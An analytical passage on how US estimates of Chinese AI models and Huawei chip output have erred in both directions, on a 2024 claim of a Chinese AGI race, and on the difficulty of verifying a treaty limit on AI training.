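Estimates of China's AI capability have been wrong in both directions. Americans underestimated Chinese models before 2025, and the more cautious forecasters underestimated smuggling. Estimates of China's own chipmaking have more often been too high, at least when they came from Chinese officials with a reason to boast or from Americans who wanted to sell to China. In a text for the Hudson Institute, David Feith, a former national security official, cited estimates that Huawei would produce 1 to 2 percent as much advanced AI computing power as the United States in 2026. Epoch AI made a similar case in 2025, noting that Huawei's chips had many defects and went to many separate developers.

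These errors partly explain one another. Someone who looked only at Chinese factories would have underestimated Chinese models, because American chips that were smuggled or weakened for export, clever engineering and published research made up for some of the shortfall in Chinese chips. Someone who looked only at the models might have wrongly concluded that China no longer needed American chips. Neither a general belief that hawks exaggerate China's strength nor a general belief that China is always ahead of the estimates would have been a good guide to both R1 and Huawei.

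The best-known hawkish claim about China's intentions went well beyond its evidence. In 2024 the commission claimed that China was racing to AGI but offered no proof, and the evidence that has emerged since concerns companies far more than the government. The estimate was tilted in the sense that its confidence was unwarranted, but nobody has shown that the claim was false. Some sceptics also overreached when they said there was no race, since DeepSeek had already announced that AGI was its goal. Beijing's aims may also have changed after R1 made Chinese success look possible, so a claim that was wrong in 2024 could have become true by 2026.

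Counting launchers eventually settled the argument over the missile gap. For a government considering the draft agreement, the most important probability is that China would secretly break a limit it had signed, and no such count exists for it. China has never signed a limit on training AI, so there is no record to show whether trust or suspicion on that point is justified.
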